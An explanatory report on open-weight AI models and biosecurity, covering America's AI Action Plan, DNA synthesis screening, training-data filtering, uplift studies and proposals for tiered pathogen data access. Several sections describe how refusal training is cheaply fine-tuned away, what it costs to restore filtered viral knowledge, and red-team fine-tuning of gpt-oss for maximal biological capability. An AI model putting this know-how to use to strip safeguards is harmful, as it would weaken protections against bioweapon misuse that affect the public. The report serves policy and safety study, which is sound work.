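# Biosecurity experts on open-weight AI models and the biosecurity measures in America's AI Action Plan

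## What the Action Plan says about open models and biosecurity

In America's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, the White House promises to support open-weight AI models, which anyone can download, run and modify. The plan also includes checks on orders for synthetic DNA and government tests of the most capable models, to counter the use of AI to make biological weapons. Researchers in biosecurity, which aims to prevent the accidental or deliberate release of dangerous organisms, have had to work out how far these measures make up for the risks of supporting open-weight models.

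### Weights, uplift and screening

A trained AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models to themselves, and customers reach those models over the internet. A developer who publishes the weights gives up that control. A hospital, say, can then run the model on its own computers and never send a patient's record to an outside company. It can also fine-tune the model, which means training the finished model further on new data to change what it can or will do. With enough old discharge letters, the hospital could teach its copy to draft new ones in the house style. (Many people call such models "open source", though developers who publish weights often keep back the training data and code.)

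Chatbots run on general language models, while biological AI models learn from biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences. Evo 2, a biological model from February 2025 with 40 billion weights, was the largest of its kind, according to Melissa Hopkins in *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, a commentary from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Hopkins argues that language models mainly increase the number of people who could make a known pathogen, while some biological models could also make the worst case worse by helping to create a pathogen that existing drugs and vaccines do not stop. She adds that the distinction is getting less clear because language models can now work directly with biological ones.

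Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI model than with the tools they would otherwise have. Researchers can measure it by giving some novices a chatbot and others a search engine, then comparing how far each group gets in a laboratory exercise.

Someone who designs something biological with a model's help still needs physical material to make it. Biologists routinely buy DNA and RNA made to order. In nucleic acid synthesis screening, the supplier checks the order and the customer before making anything. Hopkins, Cicero and Inglesby (2025) recount in *Response to AI Action Plan Request for Comment* that a Guardian journalist bought a small fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier in 2006. The fragment could not have produced a virus, but the purchase exposed gaps in the checks. Most suppliers have since committed to screening through an industry group, the International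 Gene Synthesis Consortium. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, describes screening as voluntary until President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which made buying from companies that screen a condition of federal research funding.

### The three headings

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* has three "pillars". The first, on accelerating innovation, includes the section "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI". The third, on international diplomacy and security, ends with a section on evaluating national security risks in frontier models (the most capable ones) and another titled "Invest in Biosecurity". The full text is in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial copy in Georgetown's archive of AI laws and policies. The open-model section does not discuss biology, and open weights do not come up in the biosecurity section.

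The administration supports open models partly for commercial reasons. Startups can build on them without depending on a closed provider, and businesses and governments can use them on data too sensitive to send to a vendor. Academic researchers often cannot run rigorous experiments without access to a model's weights. The administration also argues that open models could become global standards in business and research, and that the United States should want those standards to be American. Four of the plan's five recommended actions concern computing power and research planning. Only the fifth deals with open models as such. It directs the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, to hold meetings to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt them.

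Under the Action Plan, whether and how to release a model is "fundamentally up to the developer". For biosecurity, this is the most important statement in the plan's section on open models.

Under "Invest in Biosecurity", the administration accepts that AI "could create new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens". It proposes to screen for those actors when they try to buy material. Institutions that receive federal research money would have to use suppliers that robustly screen both sequences and customers, and the government would enforce this requirement instead of relying on voluntary attestation. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) would arrange for suppliers to share data on suspicious customers.

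Both of the plan's security headings include testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body within the standards institute NIST, is to lead this work. It will evaluate frontier models for biological and other risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers", and separately examine foreign models for hidden backdoors. The plan's stated reason for testing American models is that their risks "are likely to be a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess". On that reasoning, testing is at least partly intelligence-gathering, and is useful even if it doesn't stop any particular release.

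| Recommended action | Who leads | Whom it would bind |
|---|---|---|
| Encourage smaller businesses to adopt open models | NTIA | Nobody |
| Buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that screen | No agency named | Institutions with federal research funding |
| Share data on suspicious customers between suppliers | OSTP | Nobody, unless a later rule requires it |
| Test frontier models for biological and other risks | CAISI | Nobody; developers take part by agreement |

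All of these are "Recommended Policy Actions" for federal agencies, so the plan by itself binds no company or laboratory. The funding condition comes closest to doing so, but Hopkins points out that an earlier Trump order, number 14292, already included it and provided for its enforcement, and that a revised screening framework was due on 1 August 2025. The White House did not release its national screening policy until 5 November 2026.

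### What biosecurity groups asked for

The administration invited public comment before writing the plan, and two of the main biosecurity organizations replied in March 2025. Hopkins and her coauthors, writing for the Johns Hopkins center, judged that the models available then could not yet lead to high-consequence biological harm. They expected that to change, possibly within a year or two, and stressed that developers cannot predict well which abilities a new model will have. They also agreed with the administration that it should avoid "excessive regulations that attempt to eliminate all potential risks".

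Their four recommendations were to have the government's AI testing institute develop biosecurity evaluations and eventually standards, to invest in data and computing, to keep the existing screening framework, and to train people in both AI and biology. On the first, they reported that AI companies repeatedly told them it would be useful for government to say which biological risks matter most. They offered DNA synthesis as a precedent, since the American suppliers that led on screening also lead the market. This suggests that screening has not ruined those suppliers, but a correlation among a few large firms doesn't show that screening won them customers.

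The other reply came from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also runs a biosecurity program. In *Public Comment*, Carter and Teran asked for stronger synthesis screening, updated every two years, and a bigger role for the testing institute. They also wanted research on safeguards for biological AI models and for AI agents working in laboratories, where they considered methods for evaluating the risks underdeveloped. They wanted the United States to lead in spreading screening abroad. Their argument for putting screening first best explains the eventual plan. They called synthesis "a key bottleneck" between digital information and biological reality, so a check there works whether an open or closed model produced the design.

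Neither group listed a limit on releasing weights among its priorities, so the administration did not reject a main request from either when it published the plan without one.

RAND, a nonprofit research institute that has long advised the US government, studies how much AI could help an attacker and how developers can protect their weights from theft. Its researchers publish under their own names and have reached different conclusions about the biological risk, so there is no single RAND position. SecureBio, a nonprofit in Massachusetts, builds tests of what AI models can do in virology and works on detecting new pathogens early.

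### The Johns Hopkins verdict

Melissa Hopkins wrote her guide to the finished plan within days of its publication. She identifies three of the plan's screening and testing measures as main recommendations of the center: the funding condition, the evaluations led by CAISI, and the work on the science of measuring AI models. She also welcomes the data-sharing provision, because a supplier currently cannot know what a customer has ordered elsewhere.

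Her reservations are about how agencies carry out the plan. She thinks CAISI should concentrate on pandemic-level risks by deciding which outcomes are worst, working out which model abilities could lead to them, and only then writing the tests. She says the leading companies already largely run dozens of evaluations across every kind of biological hazard, and that doing the same at CAISI would cost too much and draw attention to lesser dangers. She also thinks CAISI should pay attention to a very small number of biological models alongside the frontier language models because, although they are smaller, their training data may give them more worrying biological abilities.

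She attaches conditions to open-weight models but does not oppose them. She thinks the models small businesses would adopt are probably not trained on the kinds of biological data that cause concern, but she wants this checked rigorously as models grow. She insists that CAISI set standards for hazardous biological datasets, and for who may access them, before any push to adopt open-weight biological models. Her reason is that anyone can retrain an open model on public data. She thinks further analysis is needed to decide whether the same standards should apply to language models.

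The guide's most restrictive idea appears under the heading on aligning protection measures with allies. Hopkins proposes export controls on the weights of a narrow class of biological models, those that could help create pathogens with pandemic potential. Foreign users can download any openly released weights, so it is hard to see how a developer could openly release a model under such a control. For nearly all models, the guide is compatible with the administration's enthusiasm for open release, but it probably isn't for a handful of biological ones.

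### The gap between the measures

Under the three headings, the plan provides for a control on physical material and a source of information about models, but it sets no biosecurity condition on the release of weights.

If Carter and Teran are right about the bottleneck, the plan is less contradictory than it looks, because a government can let designs and software circulate while guarding the step at which they are used to make biological material. The administration has since followed this approach. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), the screening policy of November 2026 puts its duties on suppliers and their customers, and not necessarily on AI developers. The White House's July 2026 policy on high-risk life sciences research likewise does not prohibit purely computational work, including the development of models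 that could design new biological agents, unless an entity of concern such as a hostile country is involved. Congress has passed no broad AI law that would cover what these policies leave out.

The testing part of the arrangement is harder to defend as a safeguard for open models. A test protects people only if somebody acts on the result. If CAISI finds a dangerous ability in a closed model, the company can tighten its safeguards or withdraw the model even after launch. The developer of an open model needs the result before publication, but under the plan CAISI tests by agreement and the developer then decides what to do. The guide's advice on protecting weights, which borrows from a RAND report, doesn't help either, because limiting staff access and hardening systems against theft are sensible precautions for weights that a company means to keep, not for weights it plans to publish.

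### The administration's position since July 2025

Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) described the plan's support for open models as unexpected, because members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from knowledge the United States shared. The support was also a change from the Biden years. According to the AI newsletter Interconnects, Biden's executive order had little on open models beyond grouping them with the very large models that needed testing before release, although a later NTIA report was far more positive about them.

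The position came under pressure in the summer of 2026. On 2 June President Trump signed an order under which companies may voluntarily submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). In July, OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Both companies sell closed models and stand to gain from scrutiny of open ones, as critics including David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, quickly pointed out. That month a senior White House official did not rule out executive action over Chinese open models, Semafor reported. Michael Kratsios, who heads OSTP, reportedly answered rumors of a clampdown by insisting that the Action Plan's policy still stood, though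 the source for this is the blog of a software vendor, MindStudio.

The administration's next steps favored open models. On 4 August officials told developers that the new testing program would exempt open models, according to three people familiar with the policy cited by Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. The same day, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told a security conference that the administration wanted American open-source AI to become the world's preferred choice, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The exemption may not last, because officials also said the administration was considering extending the program to open models, according to people familiar with the meeting cited by Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework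 to Open Models*. A lobbyist pointed out in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that a voluntary program could do little about Chinese developers in any case.

The exemption matters for biosecurity mostly as a signal. The program tests whether models can carry out sophisticated cyberattacks, so exempting open models did not spare them any biological tests.

US policy on open weights has been less clear since August. A national security technology strategy from OSTP lists 12 subfields of AI and never mentions open weights, but Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, notes that the lists are not presented as complete and that OSTP still has to produce a separate AI plan. The testing framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote that outsiders could not establish, among other things,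 the range of models it covers. None of this reverses the July 2025 policy, but industry evidently still considers the matter open. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was urging lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, as reported by Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*. Biosecurity researchers would agree with one concession in an earlier industry letter supporting the same cause, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*: once a developer has released a model's weights, it no longer controls them, and modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse.

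## Whether released weights can be recalled and their safeguards kept

The industry letter concedes that a developer cannot take back weights once they are public and that anyone who has the weights can train away the safeguards. People often treat these two claims as one. If safeguards withstood every attempt to remove them, being unable to recall the model would matter much less. The first claim follows from how downloading works, whereas researchers can test the second by measuring how long a safeguard lasts, and their results vary a good deal with the safeguard and the model.

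### What a developer loses at release

When a company hosts a model, every request passes through computers it controls. It can monitor for misuse, ban a customer, patch a weakness for everyone at once, or withdraw the model. It can do none of this with a copy on somebody else's machine. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models come with "no undo button". Developers can forbid harmful uses in a license, but they struggle to enforce it. The paper cites allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's open models, although the license prohibited this.

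Suppose a company launches a language model in January. In July an outside researcher discovers that it reliably helps with a dangerous step in making a pathogen, an ability the tests before launch had missed. If the company hosts the model, it can block such requests that afternoon, search six months of logs for customers who made them, close their accounts and call the police, though it can't take back the answers those customers already have. If the company published the weights, it has no logs of what people did with their own copies. It can delete the download page and put out a corrected version, and well-meaning users will probably switch. But anyone who wants the dangerous ability will learn from the company's warning that the January copy has it, and will keep that copy.

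Most risk management therefore has to happen before release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) advises developers to assess both the model they plan to publish and the range of modified versions other people might make.

Recalling a model does less good, though, if an equally capable open model is about to appear. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. According to *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, OpenAI published its open model gpt-oss in August 2025, and within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable safety evaluations. If OpenAI had somehow withdrawn gpt-oss that autumn, a determined user would have lost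 little. Similarly, removing a dangerous ability from a closed, hosted model keeps that ability out of circulation only until open developers catch up.

This is a good reply for a model of average capability, but a poor one for a model more capable than other open models, because delaying its release by a few months could give governments time to prepare. The reply is also less reassuring when every developer relies on it, because each release then becomes part of the baseline that justifies the next, and nobody has to decide whether the overall level of risk is acceptable.

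### Which safeguards survive a download

Developers train most chatbots to refuse dangerous requests. This training changes the weights, so downloaded copies also refuse, but further training can cheaply remove the refusals. Özcan and colleagues report thousands of "uncensored" versions of open models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, including hundreds of versions of gpt-oss.

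Companies that host models also run filters, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. Anyone who downloads a model can run it without these filters.

With data filtering, the developer leaves hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Refusal training seems to change the model's behavior only superficially and leave most of the knowledge in place, which would explain why it is so easy to undo. A filtered model has less hazardous knowledge to recover, so someone would have to teach it the material. The effort required depends on the safeguard's tamper resistance, which is how well it survives deliberate modification of the model.

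| Safeguard | Where it operates | After a download | After deliberate retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | In the weights | Still there | Gone, at little cost |
| Filters on requests and answers | In the host's software | Gone, unless the new user runs them | Not applicable |
| Data filtering | In what the model never learned | Still there | Lasts longer, depending on access to the missing data |

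### The best result for language models

The strongest evidence for data filtering comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford. The team trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and varied what they left out. They used a keyword list to flag suspicious documents. In the strictest version, they removed all the flagged documents, about 8% of the main training data. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of training and restored the harmless ones. This two-step check used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

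To measure the effect of filtering, the researchers tested the models on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer on the standard multiple-choice test scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also added a harder version in which the model never sees the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, and their general abilities showed no clear decline.

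The filtered models also substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. Harmless retraining didn't restore the knowledge either. That matters for users like the hospital that fine-tunes a model on its discharge letters, because fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken some safeguards that developers add to a finished model.

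O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, since anyone able to run a hundred could probably run thousands. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the computing cost of reversing the safeguard at under $100, assuming that suitable data are available. The estimate depends heavily on that assumption. The dataset and tests that O'Brien's team used cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would presumably be harder to assemble, though nobody has established how much of it an attacker would need.

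Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using hazardous information that someone gives it, for example through a web search. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person with the same search tool could find the text without the model. However, a novice might find a scientific paper and still need help understanding it. O'Brien and colleagues found that adding a safeguard to the finished model helped, but no combination they tried withstood every attack. Their models were also small, weaker than other open models of their size, and were tested only with question-and-answer tasks.

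Later studies improved on the method, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents and found that filtering became more effective as models grew. For their largest models, it reduced medical ability as much as cutting training computation 7,000-fold would have. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered the data and also suppressed the topic during training. Their model, which had 1 billion weights, needed over 20 times as much medical text as a model with filtering alone to catch up with an unfiltered one. Both results are promising, but the models were far smaller than commercial ones.

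### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed that the model's safeguards would fail and tried to measure how dangerous it would then be. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They fine-tuned the model in-house to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks, and never released the fine-tuned version.

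OpenAI researchers compared the modified gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that the company had placed below its "High" threshold. A model reaches that threshold in biology when it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the rest. On outside tests run with SecureBio, it roughly matched o3 and scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's open model R1. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

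Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group agreed that even the modified model stayed below the High capability level.

This test is much more informative than checking whether the published version refuses bad requests. But OpenAI tested its own model, and test scores are only indirect evidence of uplift. The comparison also goes out of date quickly, since by August 2025 OpenAI was treating a newer closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. If the usual lag has held, open models have probably caught up with ChatGPT Agent since then. A comparison with o3 would therefore give little reassurance to a developer releasing a leading open model in December 2026.

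The study also found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability, even though OpenAI had cut several biology datasets roughly in half for gpt-oss and not for o4-mini. O'Brien and colleagues had instead tried to remove nearly everything on their topic, preferring to remove too much rather than too little. Outsiders therefore learn little from a developer's assurance that it filtered its data unless they know how strictly it did so.

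### Biological models

The developers of Evo 2, a large open DNA model, left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms such as animals, plants and fungi) out of its training data. They wanted to avoid spreading the ability to design human viruses, as Righetti, Lukosiute and Black recount in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*. The exclusion worked at first, and the published model does poorly on tasks involving eukaryotic viruses.

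Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, examined whether this protection lasts. The team, which included three researchers from SecureBio, built BioRiskEval, a set of tests of how well a model predicts viral genetic sequences, the effects of mutations and the severity of the disease a virus causes. They concluded that current filtering "may not be particularly effective", because excluded knowledge can sometimes return quickly and some of it may already be in the model. They tested only one filtered model, Evo 2. Wei, Siegel and Henderson, in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, call filtering a useful first step and add that Evo 2's predictions are still too unreliable for anyone to weaponize easily.

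Without an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, it was hard to say how much the filtering had achieved. In October 2026 Maiwald and colleagues, whose team included researchers from SecureBio and the UK AI Security Institute, measured the effect of filtering in models trained on proteins. They trained versions with and without viral proteins, at five sizes up to 3 billion weights. Filtering mainly reduced performance on viral proteins, as intended, and the reduction was greater in larger models. As model size increased, the filtered models improved 99% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in non-viral proteins, but only about 36% as much for viral proteins. Retraining nonetheless restored almost all of the lost performance, for less than $80 of computing even at the largest size. The cost rose with size, so filtering might protect much larger models better. Maiwald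 and colleagues trained each version only once, and they measured prediction, which is only indirect evidence of the ability to cause harm.

The computing cost is about the same as for the language models in *Deep Ignorance*. The main difference is that most of the relevant protein sequences are already public, whereas dangerous know-how in text takes money and expertise to compile.

Skill is also becoming less of a barrier. Righetti and colleagues report that one of them, an AI engineer with no background in biology, largely reproduced an earlier finding about Evo 2's safeguard over a weekend using an AI coding agent. They consider the risk from Evo 2 itself low because other public models already outperform it on some tasks relevant to misuse. They worry more about future models with equally fragile safeguards.

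### The argument for data standards first

Hopkins uses the same facts to argue for settling data standards before promoting open biological models. Such a model's capabilities depend heavily on its training data, so a careful developer can leave out the hazardous data. But if the excluded data are public and the weights are open, someone else can train the model on them. The order matters because nobody can recall released weights.

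Most of this holds up well. Maiwald and colleagues confirmed that protein models' abilities are linked to their training data and that the models are easy to repurpose. They also found that leaving particular virus families out of the data hurt performance mainly on those families. The models did not readily make up for the missing data with what they had learned elsewhere, which is encouraging for efforts to limit dangerous abilities by controlling data.

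The argument is weaker for data that are already public. Standards written now can't recall the viral sequences that people have been downloading for years, just as they can't recall released weights. Hopkins is mostly concerned with data that don't exist yet. She warns that automated laboratories could produce large datasets on how viruses spread and evade immunity, and proposes making managed access to such data a condition of federal funding. The Action Plan calls for minimum quality standards for biological training data, which could make a dataset more useful to everyone without limiting who gets it.

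New data may be the main bottleneck. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts protein structures, cost about $1 million to train, while the database it learned from took decades and about $12 billion to build. They suspect that harmful abilities also depend on scarce data, but say this remains uncertain.

### Tiered access to pathogen data

*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, Science, February 2026) urges governments and research funders to restrict access to a narrow set of pathogen data and leave almost everything else open. A related paper with authors from Johns Hopkins and RAND, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), sets out the proposed levels in detail.

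| Biosecurity Data Level | Data it would cover | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | Open |
| 1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed, with a record of who uses what |
| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as the ability to jump between species | Accredited users |
| 3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect humans, such as transmissibility and resistance to treatment | Approval of the intended use |
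| 4 | Variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than the natural strains | Pre-screening |

At the two highest levels, researchers would bring their code to a secure computing environment and take out only results that had been checked. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would cover private companies as well as federally funded laboratories. Scientists would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal them. The system would apply only to newly created data. Bloomfield and colleagues also think the system could help open models, because developers would have less to fear from publishing weights if the data needed to misuse them were controlled.

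Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* overstated support for the framework by reporting that more than 100 researchers had endorsed it. According to the Science paper, they had endorsed an earlier appeal that called for data access controls in general terms, and the framework expands on that appeal. The appeal came out of a 2025 meeting for the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar conference on genetic engineering. The meeting produced 27 statements, each backed by at least 10% of attendees, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*.

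A sympathetic critic at the University of Virginia raised a practical objection in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026). Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020, and companies were choosing vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of the research from those weeks might have fallen under level 3 or 4. The framework lets a panel lift restrictions during an outbreak, but the panel would have had to act before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was. An automatic exception for newly discovered pathogens might solve this, but it would leave some of the most sensitive data open.

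A dataset published openly in one country can be used in any other, and Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the plan will work in the long run only if every nation with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules. Secure environments with enough computing power to train AI models would also be expensive, so the group wants Congress to fund a shared platform that would let small laboratories comply.

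Their own paper contains the most serious doubt. They assume that the worst abilities require data linking a virus's genes to its behavior, which are expensive to produce and which a government could still control. But some models already use genetic sequences alone to predict how well a virus will do. If larger models can learn enough from the sequences in public databases, restricting new data will come too late to make much difference. They acknowledge that they would then have to revise the framework.

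## How much risk an open model adds

Restricting weights or data makes sense only if an open model would give an attacker something they couldn't easily get elsewhere. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models, the internet and other sources already allow. Defenders of open release argue that this risk is small in biology, because much of the information is already public, laboratory skill is the harder barrier, and comparable models already exist. They add that openness helps research and defense. Newer evidence supports some of these arguments much better than others.

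### Where the argument comes from

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out six questions to ask about any claimed misuse: what the threat is and who poses it, how large the risk is without open models, what defenses already exist, how much risk open models add (the marginal risk), how easily new defenses could cope, and what the analysis assumes. They applied these questions to seven published studies of different kinds of misuse and found six of the analyses incomplete. The biosecurity study identified a threat but gave no evidence of marginal risk.

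They pointed out that an incomplete analysis isn't necessarily wrong. Their method doesn't always favor openness, since they found a considerable marginal risk from open models that make fake sexual images of real people. Some of the team, though, worked at organizations that publish or host open models, such as Meta and Hugging Face. They recommended that governments fund independent research and consider further policy if it showed a significant marginal risk. They warned that open developers could hardly comply with rules that hold them responsible for how others use their models.

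NTIA, which the Action Plan later asked to promote open models, took a similar position in a July 2024 report required by Biden's executive order. NTIA measured marginal risk against closed models as well as other technologies. According to the chapter *Public Safety*, no existing model, open or closed, gave more help with biological weapons than the internet did, though future ones might. In the chapter *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, NTIA advised the government not to restrict weights for now, but to keep collecting evidence and preserve the option of restricting some classes of model later.

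### What the internet already offers

Much of the early evidence came from RAND. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had small teams role-play attackers planning a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had a chatbot, and each member could spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks. The chatbots did not measurably change the risk. OpenAI ran a similar study in which people worked alone, and found at most a mild uplift from GPT-4. Walsh (2024) objected in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that both studies tested whether people could find information, not whether they could make anything.

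At the end of 2024, the skeptics still had the stronger case. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) concluded that the public models of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk compared with internet access.

Anthropic has given the best reply to the argument that the information is already public. The internet is full of contradictory and misleading information, and a website can't help a reader who gets stuck halfway through an unfamiliar procedure. A good enough model can pick out what is reliable and answer follow-up questions, which makes public information more useful to people who couldn't find or understand it on their own.

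*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured how much AI models help novices with biology tasks. Ten people without science backgrounds answered written biology questions over two months, sometimes with AI models and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47 people, who could program but were also new to biology, worked on longer computer-based tasks, each with either models or only the internet. Across eight sets of tasks, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without.

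One of those sets was SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which asks for practical help with laboratory problems. Each question lists several statements, and the person or model has to identify all the true ones. In 2025 the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even in their own specialties. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* explains that this is worrying because, until recently, people picked up these skills only after specialized training and permission to handle dangerous pathogens. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices scored about four times as high with models as without them on another SecureBio test, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test.

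Zhang and colleagues also found that novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The comparison favored the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices often had much longer. But the comparison among novices is hard to reconcile with the claim that a model adds nothing beyond a search engine. That claim was reasonable for the chatbots RAND tested, but it is now out of date for work done at a computer.

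### Laboratory skill

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people find hard to put into words, such as recognizing by eye that a cell culture is unhealthy. If making a pathogen depends on tacit knowledge, a model that only produces text can't supply it, and someone who lacks it will fail in the lab even with excellent instructions.

*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), also published by RAND, is the sharpest criticism of this view. Brent and McKelvey argue that most supposedly tacit knowledge can be broken down into things a model can explain. Their main example is Anders Breivik, a Norwegian ultranationalist with no scientific training, who learned from online sources how to carry out the difficult chemistry for a bomb. They also questioned three models from 2024, including Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, and concluded that all three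 gave accurate guidance on recovering live poliovirus from purchased synthetic DNA. If they are right, then since 2024 anyone has been able to download a model that gives such guidance.

The weak point is that nobody followed the advice in a laboratory. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a largely sympathetic essay from the University of Virginia, leaves open whether AI lowers the barrier or "just makes the explicit parts of the workflow look deceptively easy". Breivik is also an awkward example, because he succeeded without AI. If determined people can learn this much from the internet alone, the need for laboratory skill is less of a protection than many assume, but a model also adds less to what those people can already do.

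*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports a direct test of how much AI models help novices with laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent eight weeks working alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

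Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. Among people with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked.

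This is the best evidence for the skeptics, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Experts and professional forecasters had expected 12% to finish without models and 27% with them. At the completion rates the researchers saw, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The results make a very large effect from those models unlikely, but they don't rule out a worrying one. The trial also left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, so it can't show whether a novice could manage a whole project.

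In November 2026 Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, re-examined the participants' notebooks and chats in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* Only 12 people with models had succeeded at assembling DNA. But only 29 had both the right pieces of DNA and a workable method at their last attempt, so as many as 41% of those with a sound plan may have succeeded. The original analysis had counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, which made it look as if most then failed for lack of hands-on skill. Many of them had requested several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones.

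The bad advice had often come from the models, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. Better advice might not have been enough for everyone, since participants who chose badly might also have been clumsy. Still, it is risky to treat the trial's result as a fixed limit on what text can teach.

In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, written for SecureBio, Jia, Bostock and Mak argue that the simplest routes to misuse require only basic techniques, which a beginner can learn alone in weeks, and not the judgment needed to diagnose an unfamiliar failure, which takes years to develop. The trial partly supports this. More than half of the people without AI managed to grow cells, a task that Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard without a mentor. But far fewer people completed the other core tasks, so quick success with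 one technique is weak evidence that beginners can learn the others.

### Why test scores and laboratory results differ

The studies measured different things, and mostly with models that are now old.

| Study | What it measured | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | Attack plans | Chatbots available in 2023 |
| Brent and McKelvey | Accuracy of advice | Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
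| Zhang and colleagues | Answers to computer-based tasks | o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and others |
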